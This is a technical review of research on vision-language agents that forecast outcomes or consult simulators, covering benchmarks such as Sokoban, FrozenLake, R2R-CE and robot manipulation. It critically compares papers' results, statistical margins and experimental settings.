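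The scores are not comparable with those from the original VAGEN experiment, where the full version reached 0.79 on Sokoban and 0.81 on navigation. Liu and colleagues gave their agents four turns with one action each, and sampled responses with more randomness. VAGEN's puzzle boards needed at least five moves, so the new boards must be different. Yet the commercial models' scores match those from the 2025 experiment on every shared test, which suggests that Liu and colleagues did not rerun them under the new rules. The claim that the method beats GPT-5, at 0.81 against 0.70, therefore compares scores from two versions of the tasks. The direct-action baseline has a similar problem, because its scores are the same as those of VAGEN's plain PPO run, which used the combined format and failed for a different reason.

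It matters to the method that the agent takes only one action per turn. If an agent moves right and then down before it sees another image, the result is the same as moving down and then right. An agent that infers the wrong order would lose reward even though its explanation also accounts for the result. Random effects in the environment cause the same problem, and Liu and colleagues list both multiple actions per turn and randomness as limitations.

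### Paying for surprise

Li and colleagues do the opposite with GLANCE, which gives the agent extra reward when its forecast turns out to be wrong. A small added network converts the model's internal representation of its written forecast into the kind of features the vision component extracts from images. GLANCE compares these with the features of the next real image and adds the mismatch to the reward, so the agent seeks out situations it doesn't yet predict well. Meanwhile, training adjusts the vision component and the small network to reduce the mismatch. The small network tends to learn too fast, which makes the bonus vanish early, so Li and colleagues reset the network whenever the mismatch stops changing.

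Adding the bonus to VAGEN's base version raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.80, with most of the gain on Sokoban (0.61 to 0.74). Adding it to the full version raised the score from 0.81 to 0.86. Li and colleagues' figure for the full version is 0.01 below the original. The agent improved in the full version even though the judge rewarded accurate forecasts and the curiosity bonus rewarded inaccurate ones. The two rewards can coexist because the judge's reward affects what the agent writes, while the bonus affects where it goes. All of GLANCE's variants write a description and a forecast before acting, so the gains measure what a forecast can add as a source of training reward, without comparison to a policy that acts directly.

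## Giving ready-made agents a simulator to consult

The VAGEN agents wrote their own forecasts, so an agent could fail because its forecast was wrong or because it used a correct forecast poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian et al., 2026) rules out wrong forecasts by letting nine VLMs try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real.

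The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, their mini versions, two Llama 4 models and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. The models had no training on the tasks or the tool, only instructions and a worked example in the prompt.

### Choosing between the world and its copy

The agents faced FrozenLake, Sokoban, navigation and arm manipulation, all taken from VAGEN. At turn t the agent outputs an action a_t and a choice c_t of where to run it:

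- If c_t = E, the action runs in the real environment and the state changes: S_{t+1} = E(S_t, a_t).
- If c_t = W, it runs in the copy, which returns S_pred = W(S_t, a_t), and the real state stays as it was.

Either way, the agent receives up to three images of the result, which are added to the same history. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or has used 15 turns.

The manipulation prompt shows how the simulator could help. The agent must line up a red cube and a green cube, and it has two sets of coordinates but doesn't know which cube each one belongs to. In the worked example, it simulates picking up whatever is at the first position, sees which cube rises, and then plans the real move.

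Qian and colleagues compared three prompts. The first never mentions the simulator, the second lets the agent use it, and the third requires the agent to simulate before every real action. Because all three also ask the model to describe the scene and explain its reasoning before it acts, the experiment measures what a simulator adds to written reasoning, not what it adds to a direct policy.

Simulating an action uses one of the agent's 15 turns, just as taking it does. In navigation, rotating right in simulation therefore has little benefit, because an agent that really rotates sees the same view, is already facing that way, and can rotate back. Simulation is more useful where a mistake is permanent, such as stepping into a hole in FrozenLake or pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

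### Success with and without access

The table gives average success rates in the three modes. The last column is the share of episodes in which the agent called an optional simulator at least once.

| Model | Hidden | Optional | Forced | Used when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61% |
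| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% |

Optional access to a simulator lowered the average score for six models, raised it slightly for two and left one unchanged. Qian and colleagues report losses of up to 5% in their abstract, but their results include larger ones. The average fell by 0.06 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and by 0.08 for Llama-4-Maverick. On single tasks, Maverick's score fell by 0.11 in navigation and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell by 0.16 in FrozenLake.

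The averages weight every episode equally, and the reported usage rates imply 300 navigation episodes, 256 manipulation episodes and 64 for each puzzle. Navigation and manipulation therefore make up about four fifths of each average, which obscures GPT-5's gains on the puzzles. Its score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on FrozenLake and from 0.06 to 0.14 on Sokoban, barely changed on manipulation, and fell from 0.74 to 0.71 on navigation. If the four tasks counted equally, its average gain would be between 0.04 and 0.05 instead of 0.01.

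GPT-5's gains came in the two puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, where mistakes can be permanent. The other models don't reliably follow this pattern. On FrozenLake, three of them improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. Sokoban provides little evidence either way, because no model scored above 0.06 without the simulator. The navigation results are more consistent, with access to the simulator lowering the scores of eight of the nine models and improving none.

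How often a model called the simulator had little to do with how much it benefited. Llama-4-Maverick called it in almost every episode, and its performance fell the most. Within the GPT family, the smaller models called it more often than the larger ones, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a sign that the larger models are more self-confident. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weakest of the nine models, called it least.

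### Outcomes that changed without a simulation

Qian and colleagues also compared the two modes episode by episode. They counted the simulator as helping when an agent failed without access to it and succeeded with access, and as hurting when the reverse happened. Overall, the simulator hurt more often than it helped on the agent tasks.

The "helped" and "hurt" labels attribute changes to the simulator that it can't have caused. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only one of 300 navigation episodes, yet the outcome changed in 31% of the episodes, split almost evenly between helped and hurt. The prompt with simulator access is longer because it explains the tool, and the different wording alone can change what a model does. Qian and colleagues ran each case only once per mode, so their data can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of a simulation.

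The difference between the two counts is more informative. For GPT-5, the percentages work out to 64 episodes where the simulator helped and 58 where it hurt, which is no evidence of an effect either way. For Llama-4-Maverick, they work out to 79 helped and 134 hurt. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, and Maverick called the simulator nearly every time, so access to the simulator probably did lower its performance.

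### When simulation is compulsory

Every model performed worse when it had to simulate before every action than when the simulator was hidden or optional. GPT-5-mini's score fell the most, from 0.41 to 0.16, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Qian and colleagues conclude that compulsory use amplifies the weaknesses they saw when use was optional.

The turn limit probably explains much of the drop. When forced to use the simulator, GPT-4o-mini called it an average of 12.3 times per episode, which left fewer than three of its 15 turns for real actions. It had used about nine turns when the simulator was hidden. GPT-5, when forced, made only 1.7 calls per FrozenLake episode and scored 0.91, its best result in any mode. In navigation it made 6.7 calls, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Simulating first roughly doubles the turns a plan needs, so the limit lowers scores most on long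 tasks. A separate limit for simulator calls would have shown how much of the loss came from poor use of the tool.

Success also fell as the number of calls in an episode rose. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated calls as a sign of confusion, with the agent calling the simulator again instead of acting on what it has seen. That may be right, but harder episodes also lead to more calls, and each call uses up a turn, so the correlation would appear even if every simulation were helpful.

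### Three ways to waste a correct prediction

To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases, drew up categories of success and failure, and had GPT-4o label the rest by comparing each agent's two attempts. GPT-4o's main label matched the human one in 82% of the 60 cases. Like the helped and hurt counts, the labels attribute outcomes to the simulator even when it may not have affected them.

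The failures fall into three groups. In the first, the agent simulates at the wrong time or asks for the wrong thing. It may skip simulation before a risky move, use turns to confirm an obvious one, or describe the action too vaguely for the result to be useful.

In the second, the agent misreads the result. Even an exact simulator returns pictures, and a model that misjudges where a hole is on the real board can misjudge it on the simulated one. The experiment therefore rules out prediction errors but not perception errors.

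The prompts may have made this worse. They describe the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative" and tell the agent to treat it as something to check against, although it was exact on these tasks. Qian and colleagues report that agents often discounted what the simulator showed and became more confident in their first, mistaken belief, but the agents were partly following the prompts when they did this.

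In the third group, the agent reads the result correctly but makes no progress with it. This was the main problem on the agent tasks, where agents got stuck repeating actions or kept revising a plan without carrying it out.

An agent can also do all of this well and gain little, because it tests only its first idea. If that idea is wrong, the simulation may show that it fails without showing what would succeed. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several candidates and comparing the results, as systems that rank sampled actions do. They also suggest reinforcement learning that rewards useful calls and penalizes repeated ones.

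### Image questions and an imperfect simulator

A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions about images, such as whether a chair moved left or right between two photographs. These questions have no environment to copy, so the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator. The agent picks an image, writes a description of the change to simulate, and receives frames from the generated video.

Prediction error is again a possible factor, since Qian and colleagues noticed occasional visual errors in the frames. Many requests were also vague and produced ambiguous videos. The "fewer than 1%" usage rate in the abstract comes from these questions, where GPT-5 never called the generator and GPT-4o called it on 0.2% of them. The two Llama models called it on more than a third, but their average accuracy stayed at 0.60 and 0.58. No model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.01.

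The GPT-5 results also show how much answers can change through noise alone. On 3DSRBench, a set of questions about spatial relations, 13% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after it gained access to a tool it never used.

### The same task names, different tests

The scores with the simulator hidden are very different on some tasks from VAGEN's scores for commercial models, even though they look like a rerun of those models. The VAGEN columns give the figures Wang and colleagues reported.

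| Task | GPT-5, simulator hidden | GPT-5, VAGEN | GPT-4o, simulator hidden | GPT-4o, VAGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Navigation | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Manipulation | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The differences are not consistently in one direction, and the ranking of the models also changes. GPT-5 beats GPT-4o on manipulation in VAGEN but loses to it by a wide margin here.

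Qian and colleagues allowed 15 turns with up to three actions each, while Wang and colleagues allowed three or four turns. The prompts also differed, as did the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is (0 in Qian and colleagues' experiment, 0.7 in VAGEN). More turns should make the tasks easier, so something else must explain Qian and colleagues' lower scores.

Formatting is a likely reason that many of GPT-5's actions were invalid. With the simulator hidden, only half of its manipulation actions and 15% of its Sokoban actions were valid. VAGEN separated manipulation commands with a vertical bar. Qian and colleagues used a comma, which also separates the coordinates inside each command, so the text is harder to parse. They also capped output at 2,048 tokens per turn, and a model that reasons at length could reach the cap before it writes an action.

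Scores from the two papers therefore cannot be reliably compared, even for the same model on the same task. For example, VAGEN's small trained agent reached 0.97 on manipulation and GPT-5 reached 0.20 with an exact simulator, but this gap is not evidence that training beats simulation. Comparisons between modes within one paper are safer because the settings stay the same.

### A model trained to look at the outcome

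Training might teach a model to use a predicted outcome. *Reflective Planning* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated puzzles in which a robot arm fits coloured pieces into a board. Most boards have interlocking pieces that fit only in a certain order, so an early mistake can force the robot to remove pieces. The VLM, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, outputs commands such as "pick up yellow", and scripted controllers carry them out.

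Feng and colleagues first trained the model on 5,000 demonstrations from an expert program that knows the exact position of every piece. The model then had a 47.8% success rate on 100 unseen puzzles. In each of three further rounds of training, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles, and the expert program labelled every step with the right action.

Each step produced two training examples. In the first, the model sees the goal and the current view and has to give the next action. In the second, it also sees a planned sequence of actions and an image of the state that sequence led to, taken from later in the same attempt. The expert's answer is the same in both. When the planned sequence ends badly, the model has to learn to give a different first action from the one in the plan.

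At run time the model proposes an action, and an image generator, trained on about a million transitions from the puzzles, draws the result. The model proposes the next action from that image, and the process repeats for five steps. The model then sees the last image alongside its plan and gives a final answer, and the robot executes one action from it. In one puzzle the model first planned to pick up a purple brick. The generated image showed little progress, and the model chose the yellow brick instead.

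| Version after three rounds of training | Success | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome images in training or at run time | 77.8% | not reported |
| Outcome images in training only | 82.2% | 0.45 |
| Training, plus generated images at run time | 82.4% | 11.10 |
| Training, plus an exact simulator at run time | 85.4% | 6.05 |

Most of the improvement over 47.8% came from the extra rounds of training, which helped with or without outcome images. Including outcome images added 4.4 points, which may have come from the model learning about consequences or only from its seeing two examples per step instead of one.

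Generating images at run time added 0.2 points and made each decision about 25 times slower. Feng and colleagues included a few test data points in the generator's training set, which biases even this result in its favour. The exact simulator added 3.2 points. Each figure averages five runs on 100 puzzles, and if those 500 attempts were independent, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. After the second round of training, the version with no images at run time narrowly outperformed the other two.

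Feng and colleagues stress that the extra puzzles solved tend to be the hard ones, which require removing pieces and trying again. Adding a tree search lowered the 47.8% model's success rate to 24%, and each decision took more than six minutes. The search tried sequences of actions in the exact simulator and scored each resulting state by how many steps the expert would need to finish from there. Because a robot can always clear the board and start over, good and bad states received similar scores, and the search sometimes replaced a sound plan with a worse one.

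An exact simulator lowered the scores of most untrained models and, if anything, slightly raised the score of this trained one. But training isn't the only difference. Feng and colleagues' procedure simulates before every action, so the model never has to decide when to simulate, and the imagined steps don't use up any of the robot's real steps. Qian's agents had both of these problems, as well as a third that Feng and colleagues' training partly fixed.

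### When extra computation pays

An agent that simulates before every move wastes time on easy moves, and the untrained agents were poor at telling which moves were hard. In *DIRECT* (Dao, Ganai and colleagues, 2026), a VLM planner splits an instruction into subtasks and a separate policy moves the arm. The paper studies the closely related question of when the planner benefits from longer reasoning, a larger model or more memory of past images. None of these is a forecast, although a long chain of thought may include forecasts.

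They compared planners with reasoning on and off (or at its minimum setting, for Gemini 3 Flash) on VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark that requires multi-step reasoning.

| Planner | Score, reasoning off | Score, reasoning on | Seconds, off | Seconds, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 27.2 | 46.1 | 2.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 1.9 | 120.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2 | 64.2 | 1.9 | 15.9 |
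| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 2.3 | 7.0 |

Reasoning helped the weaker planners a lot and the stronger ones hardly at all. Even for Qwen3-VL 8B, the version without reasoning did at least as well on 44% of the tasks, while taking less than 2% as long. Reasoning helped most on tasks with an unstated physical, spatial or common-sense constraint.

The other two kinds of computation, larger models and memory, helped on different tasks. Scores did not rise steadily with model size between 2 and 235 billion parameters, but larger models could reliably command a wider range of skills. On a real arm, moving from a 9-billion to a 27-billion-parameter planner raised the success rate at folding from 0.36 to 1.00 but did not improve putting or placing objects. Memory helped when the goal depended on something no longer in view. On easy tasks, sampling a few past frames worked better than a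 method that needed much more computation.

Dao and colleagues then trained a router, a small model that reads the scene and the instruction and picks the planner to use. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 64.8 at 8.5 seconds per plan, slightly above the version that always reasons and in about half the time. These results are for the best router configuration from a large sweep, so they are probably a little high.

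The router was also tested on a real robot that bagged groceries from heaviest to lightest, with the router choosing a planner again after each item. The planner without reasoning succeeded on 47.6% of the steps, the one with reasoning on 90.5%, and the router on 95.2%. These percentages match 10, 19 and 20 out of 21, so the router's lead over constant reasoning may be a single step. Planning took an average of 6.9 seconds with the router, compared with 19.6 seconds with constant reasoning.

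The router chooses a planner before planning starts, using a model trained on records of which planner succeeded at which task. Qian's agents had no such records and had to judge in the middle of a task whether to use a turn on a simulation. A router could also choose when to simulate if someone first measured which situations benefit from simulation, but Dao and colleagues did not test this.

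## Predicting the view or the route in instruction-following navigation

Unlike some of the agents in the last set of experiments, an agent following directions through a building it has never entered has no exact copy of its environment to consult. It might be told to walk to the table at the end of the hall, turn left and stop in an office it cannot yet see. Researchers have trained agents to predict what lies ahead as a description in words, a compressed version of the next view, or a route marked on the floor.

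### How the benchmarks score a route

R2R-CE routes average 9.89 metres and their instructions about 32 words, according to *SC²-WM* (2026). RxR-CE instructions average 120 words. The simulated robot in RxR-CE is also wider and can't slide along obstacles, so it collides more easily.

An episode succeeds if the agent stops within a set distance of the goal, usually three metres. A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also penalizes detours:

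SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path, and p_i is the distance the agent walked. An agent that walks 12.5 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.8 for that episode. An agent that follows the shortest path but stops five metres short of the goal scores 0.

The usual tests use buildings that do not appear in training, with 1,839 episodes for R2R-CE and 3,669 for RxR-CE. A success rate near 50% on R2R-CE has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two agents is about 1.6 points if their failures are independent, and somewhat less if they fail on the same episodes. Retraining the same agent adds more variation. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output*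 (2026) reports 40.8% success on RxR-CE, plus or minus 1.4 points, apparently between training runs. That score includes 99 episodes counted as failures because their goals are unreachable on the simulator's floor map. Without them, it rises to 41.9%.

### Naming the next landmark

Lin, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *NavCoT*, trained a language model to name the next landmark before choosing a direction. They used the original R2R benchmark, where the agent picks from a short list of directions at each viewpoint. Their model, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, can't process images, so a captioning model describes the view in each direction. At each step the language model writes three short lines: the landmark it expects next, the option that best matches it, and the action.

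In their worked example, the instruction is to walk towards the mirror and through the open door, and the agent has just gone towards a wall with a mirror. It can stop, go forward to a bedroom, or turn right to an open door to a hallway. The model writes "open door", matches this to the third option, and turns right.

To make the training labels, Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT list the landmarks in each instruction, then used CLIP to pick the one that best fits the view in the correct direction. The forecast can therefore only be something the instruction mentions. CLIP's pick was right about 73% of the time in a manual check of 200 routes. When they trained the model to name an object from the next view instead, it completed 7 of 90 test episodes, compared with 48 for the original version. Much of the benefit seems to come from working out which part of the instruction comes next rather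 than from anticipating what the camera will show.

Lin and colleagues compared this agent with a version that outputs only the action. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Action only | Landmark, match, action |
|---|---|---|
| R2R, trained on 3,000 routes | 20.5 | 31.3 |
| RxR, English instructions | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| REVERIE, brief high-level instructions | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| R4R, pairs of R2R routes joined together | 12.8 | 13.0 |

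The gain is nearly 11 points on the first test but only one route out of 500 on the last. Even on R4R, the forecasting agent kept much closer to the route the instruction described. Naming landmarks helped a text-only model, but both agents are weak for these benchmarks. HAMT, a network that processes the images directly and writes no reasoning, did much better, reaching 57.4% on the same reduced R2R training set and 38.3% on RxR.

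Part of the forecast's value may come from training. The action-only version never learned from the landmark labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning to forecast and how much from writing the forecast down. Prompting without training did not produce the gain. GPT-4 completed 14 of the 90 episodes in the landmark format and 22 when it reasoned freely.

### Reasoning that lowers success

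In *Aux-Think*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects for written reasoning. They fine-tuned NVILA, an eight-billion-parameter VLM, on R2R-CE, where the agent moves 25 to 75 centimetres or turns 15 to 45 degrees at a time. For each of about 320,000 steps along expert routes, they gave a larger VLM the correct action and had it write reasoning that leads to that action, usually in 200 to 300 words. They didn't prompt it for a forecast, so this experiment tests long written reasoning in general.

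One agent learned to output only actions, a second to reason and then act, and a third to act and then explain. A fourth, Aux-Think, learned actions and reasoning as separate tasks with separate prompts, and output only actions at run time.

| Strategy | Success (%) | SPL (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 35.1 | 30.2 | 1.25 |
| Reason, then act | 11.4 | 8.6 | 30.62 |
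| Act, then explain | 29.0 | 23.8 | 28.97 |
| Aux-Think | 41.3 | 35.8 | 1.25 |

Reasoning before acting cut the success rate by two thirds and took about 25 times as long. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to training that taught the model to reason only about positions on the expert's route. When the model drifts off that route at run time, it often reasons wrongly about the unfamiliar position, and the wrong action that follows takes it further away. On tasks that needed more than 70 steps, both agents that wrote reasoning had success rates close to zero.

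This account doesn't fully explain the results. The agent that explained itself after acting also had a success rate six points below that of the action-only agent, even though its explanation couldn't change the action. That loss probably arose in training, where the model had to reproduce hundreds of words of reasoning with each short action. Some of the larger loss from reasoning first may have the same cause. When Wang and colleagues cut the weight of the reasoning text in training to a tenth, success rose to 15.9% for reasoning first and 30.8% for explaining afterwards, both still below the action-only agent's 35.1%.

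The same traces added 6.2 points when the model learned them as a separate task. Training the model to output its next three actions, and executing only the first, was simpler and gave about the same gain, raising success from 35.1% to 41.4% with no reasoning data. With both changes and a third task, reconstructing the instruction from the images, the agent reached 46.0%.

The result depends on how the agent learned to reason. The traces came from a model that already had the answer, and they covered only expert routes, whereas VAGEN's navigation agents learned to reason during their own episodes, which included mistakes. The length of the text may also matter, since Lin and colleagues' agent wrote only a few words at each of a handful of steps.

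Zuo, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of forecasting in *FantasyVLN*. They trained a VLM to act directly and also to act after writing text, generating a compressed image of the views ahead, or doing both. They then tested the models with and without the intermediate step. Their benchmark, LH-VLN, combines several navigation goals into one long task. The table gives the percentage of individual goals the agent reached.

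| What the model learned to produce first | Produced at run time | Skipped at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Imagined views | 7.3 | 11.2 |
| Both | 8.6 | 11.0 |

A model trained only on actions reached 2.0% of the goals. Learning to imagine views helped, but generating them at run time removed some of the gain. Text showed the opposite pattern. The agents completed only one to five whole tasks out of roughly 205 (0.49% to 2.44%), so this evidence is weak. The bottom row also isn't a clean comparison, because its score with generation skipped is identical to that of a different model, which was trained in all four modes.

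Researchers still build agents that reason before acting. *VLingNav* (2026) takes Aux-Think's result as a warning against excessive reasoning and varies how much its agent reasons. *GroundingVLN* (2026) ties each reasoning step to image coordinates, on the grounds that free-form text can contain invented visual details.

### Learning to anticipate and then acting directly

In FutureNav, prediction shapes the network during training and then drops out. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FutureNav*, combined a VLM with a second network that extracts three-dimensional geometry from ordinary camera images. They trained the combined model on four objectives at once:

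- The action objective is standard imitation. The model outputs the expert's next move, which is forward, left, right or stop.
- Inverse dynamics asks which action led from one view to the next.
- Forward dynamics gives the model the current view and the expert's action, and asks for the geometric features of the next view.
- Future generation asks for the same features without supplying the action.

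The loss that training minimises is

L = L_action + 0.1 · L_inverse + 0.1 · L_forward + 0.1 · L_generation

Only forward dynamics is a world model in the narrow sense. At run time the agent uses only the action output, so the other three objectives add no delay.

Zhang and colleagues tested each part on R2R-CE using only the benchmarks' own expert routes for training.

| Training objectives | Success (%) | SPL (%) | Gain in success |
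|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 50.1 | 45.1 | |
| Action + inverse dynamics | 50.8 | 45.8 | +0.7 |
| Action + future generation | 51.6 | 46.9 | +1.5 |
| Action + forward dynamics | 53.0 | 48.3 | +2.9 |
| All four | 55.1 | 50.1 | +5.0 |

The three separate gains sum to 5.1 points, almost exactly the combined gain. The gains from inverse dynamics and future generation could each be noise in a single test, the gain from forward dynamics is borderline, and the combination is about three standard errors above the baseline. Forward dynamics may help more than future generation because the action determines the next view. Without the action, the model has to predict a blend of the views that would follow each possible move, unless it has already worked out the right move.

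FutureNav's total gain shrank from 5.0 points to between 0.9 and 1.7 when the model predicted features that describe appearance instead of geometry. This supports predicting how a scene's geometry changes, but gives little support to predicting future images in general. With the extra objectives, the full model also learned faster, matching the action-only agent's final score after about 63% of the training schedule.

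*Anticipate Before Acting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method that predicts further ahead, and the gain was smaller. The navigator was trained to predict a summary of the view 32 steps later, again using no future images at run time. Success on R2R-CE rose from 30.0% to 31.4%, and from 44.8% to 45.8% in a version with more training data. Nearly all of the gain came on routes longer than ten metres, where success rose by 3.9 and 2.9 points respectively. Only 546 episodes have routes that long, so each gain amounts to about 20 more successful episodes or fewer. The extra training data added 14.9 points to the same baseline, about ten times as much as the prediction objective.

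They also gave the agent the true future image at run time, and success jumped to 71.8%. That image came from the expert's route, so it showed which way to go as well as what lay ahead, which makes the result less encouraging for forecasting than it looks.

An ablation in *UNeMo* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), run on the original R2R with its fixed viewpoints, bears on whether a prediction can also help at run time. The agent first scores the places it could go. A world model then predicts the visual features of the view from the top-scoring place, and the agent uses the prediction to update all the scores before it moves.

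The baseline agent, NavGPT2, succeeded on 70.0% of unseen R2R episodes. Training it with the world model as an extra task, without feeding the prediction back into the decision, raised this to 71.5%, and feeding the prediction back raised it to 72.9%. In this comparison, the gain splits about evenly between learning to predict and using the prediction. However, a simpler network that predicted future features only as a training task reached 72.4%, which leaves only 0.5 points for feedback at run time. Huang and colleagues' main results list the full system at 72.1%, which is 0.8 points lower than in their ablation and also below the simpler network. The evidence that prediction helps in training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps at the moment of decision.

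### A waypoint and a corridor in place of a view

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Future Views* that a navigator needs to know where the route goes but doesn't need a picture of what it will see. Their system, FS-Nav, has three components.

The first is a small network with 9.45 million parameters. It takes the instruction and a map that the agent builds as it moves, using a depth camera and odometry (a running estimate of its own position). It outputs a waypoint about 1.5 metres ahead on the route and a corridor, which is a band covering the route out to three metres. The second component is an ordinary drawing program that marks the waypoint and corridor on the current camera image and on a top-down map. The third is a three-billion-parameter VLM, which takes both pictures, the instruction and recent camera frames, and outputs the next few moves.

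The first network learns from expert routes to predict the path the expert took next. It doesn't take a candidate action as input, so it is a world model only in the broad sense, and its output is close to a short plan.

This makes the forecast fast. It takes 66.7 milliseconds on one graphics card, which Wu and colleagues found was more than 500 times faster than generating five future frames with Wan2.2, a five-billion-parameter video generator. Generating the video would therefore take over 33 seconds per decision, which is impractical for a moving robot. However, Wan2.2 is a large general-purpose model, and methods that predict only compressed features also need much less computation than video generation. In FS-Nav, the VLM takes most of the time, at 2.4 to 2.9 seconds per decision. Giving the VLM the top-down map as well as the marked camera image adds almost 0.6 seconds, several times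 as long as the forecast takes.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of the forecast on R2R-CE, with navigators that trained only on R2R.

| Forecast supplied to the navigator | Success (%) | SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9 | 36.6 |
| Waypoint | 43.0 | 38.2 |
| Corridor | 43.7 | 38.9 |
| Waypoint and corridor | 44.4 | 39.6 |

The full forecast added 3.5 points. The three forecasting versions differ by 0.7 points each, or about 13 episodes, which is too small to show whether the corridor is better than the waypoint or whether the agent needs both. A control that gave the navigator the map of where it had been, with no forecast, added 0.5 points. The forecast added the other 3.0, so most of the gain comes from the predicted route rather than the extra map image.

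The control doesn't rule out an advantage in training data. Wu and colleagues used the same forecasting network in all these experiments, and it was trained on R2R, RxR and a large additional set of routes called ScaleVLN. The navigator without a forecast was trained only on R2R, so some of the 3.0 points may come from the forecasting network's additional training routes. Training a second navigator directly on the same routes would test this.

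Success depended heavily on forecast quality. A navigator trained with perfect forecasts, taken from the expert's route, scored 11.1% when tested with the network's imperfect ones, far below the agent with no forecast. It had learned to rely on the markings and had no practice with wrong ones. FS-Nav avoids this by training the navigator on the network's own forecasts, errors included. With perfect forecasts in both training and testing, success was 72.3%, but this figure, like the 71.8% for true future images, partly measures the benefit of seeing the expert's route.

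### A lead of four episodes

Wu and colleagues describe FS-Nav as state of the art, based partly on its 60.7% success rate on R2R-CE. The closest competitor in their comparison, JanusVLN, outputs actions directly without predicting the future and reaches 60.5%. The difference is about four episodes out of 1,839. On RxR-CE, FS-Nav trails JanusVLN by 1.1 points, though it follows the reference route slightly more closely. Its SPL is lower on both benchmarks. The table adds FutureNav and lists success, then SPL, in percent.

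| Agent | Model size | Sensors | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Nav | 3 billion | camera, depth, odometry | 60.7 / 55.9 | 55.1 / 46.5 |
| JanusVLN | 7 billion | camera | 60.5 / 56.8 | 56.2 / 47.5 |
| JanusVLN, no external data | 7 billion | camera | 52.8 / 49.2 | 51.4 / 44.3 |
| FutureNav | 4 billion | camera | 65.4 / 61.3 | 60.9 / 52.8 |
| FutureNav, no external data | 4 billion | camera | 55.1 / 50.1 | 54.5 / 46.0 |

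FS-Nav and JanusVLN differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of forecasting. FS-Nav has depth and odometry, which should help it, but its VLM is less than half the size of JanusVLN's, which may hurt it. A tie could mean that forecasting does nothing, that it makes up for a smaller model, or that better sensors make up for a harmful forecast. Wu and colleagues' table also leaves out FutureNav, which had outperformed both agents five months earlier using a single camera.

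In these experiments, training data had a larger effect than any forecast except those that used the expert's own future. JanusVLN gained 7.7 points on R2R-CE from external data, with no change to its design. The ablations are also limited evidence about stronger navigators, because their baselines are far below the top of the leaderboard. FS-Nav's forecast helped a navigator that started at 40.9%, but nobody has shown that it adds as much to one that starts at 60%.

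The ablations are still better evidence, since they hold most of these factors fixed. FutureNav's is the cleanest. Its best R2R-CE score is 15.3 points higher than its action-only version's. As a rough split, the prediction objectives account for 5.0 of those points and external data for the other 10.3.

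## Robot arms that write out their reasoning before moving

Long written reasoning cut a navigator's success rate by two thirds in the Aux-Think experiment, but a year earlier, written reasoning had helped a robot arm. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a VLA model to write several lines of text before each movement, which they called embodied chain of thought. The model completed far more tasks than a version that learned from the same recordings but output only movements. Later experiments tested which lines matter, and whether the arm needs them when it moves or only during training.

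### Six lines of text per movement

Zawalski and colleagues built on OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters that turns a camera image and an instruction into one small arm movement at a time. Before moving, their version writes six things in a fixed order. Other robot policies generate a picture of the next subgoal at this point. The table uses the sample task of putting a grey sponge on a yellow towel.

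| Line | What the model writes | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | the instruction, rephrased | whole task |
| Plan | move to the sponge, pick it up, move to the towel, put it down | whole task |
| Subtask | move to the sponge | now |
| Move | move down | next four time steps |
| Gripper | the gripper's pixel position in the image | now |
| Objects | each object's name and a box around it, in pixels | now |

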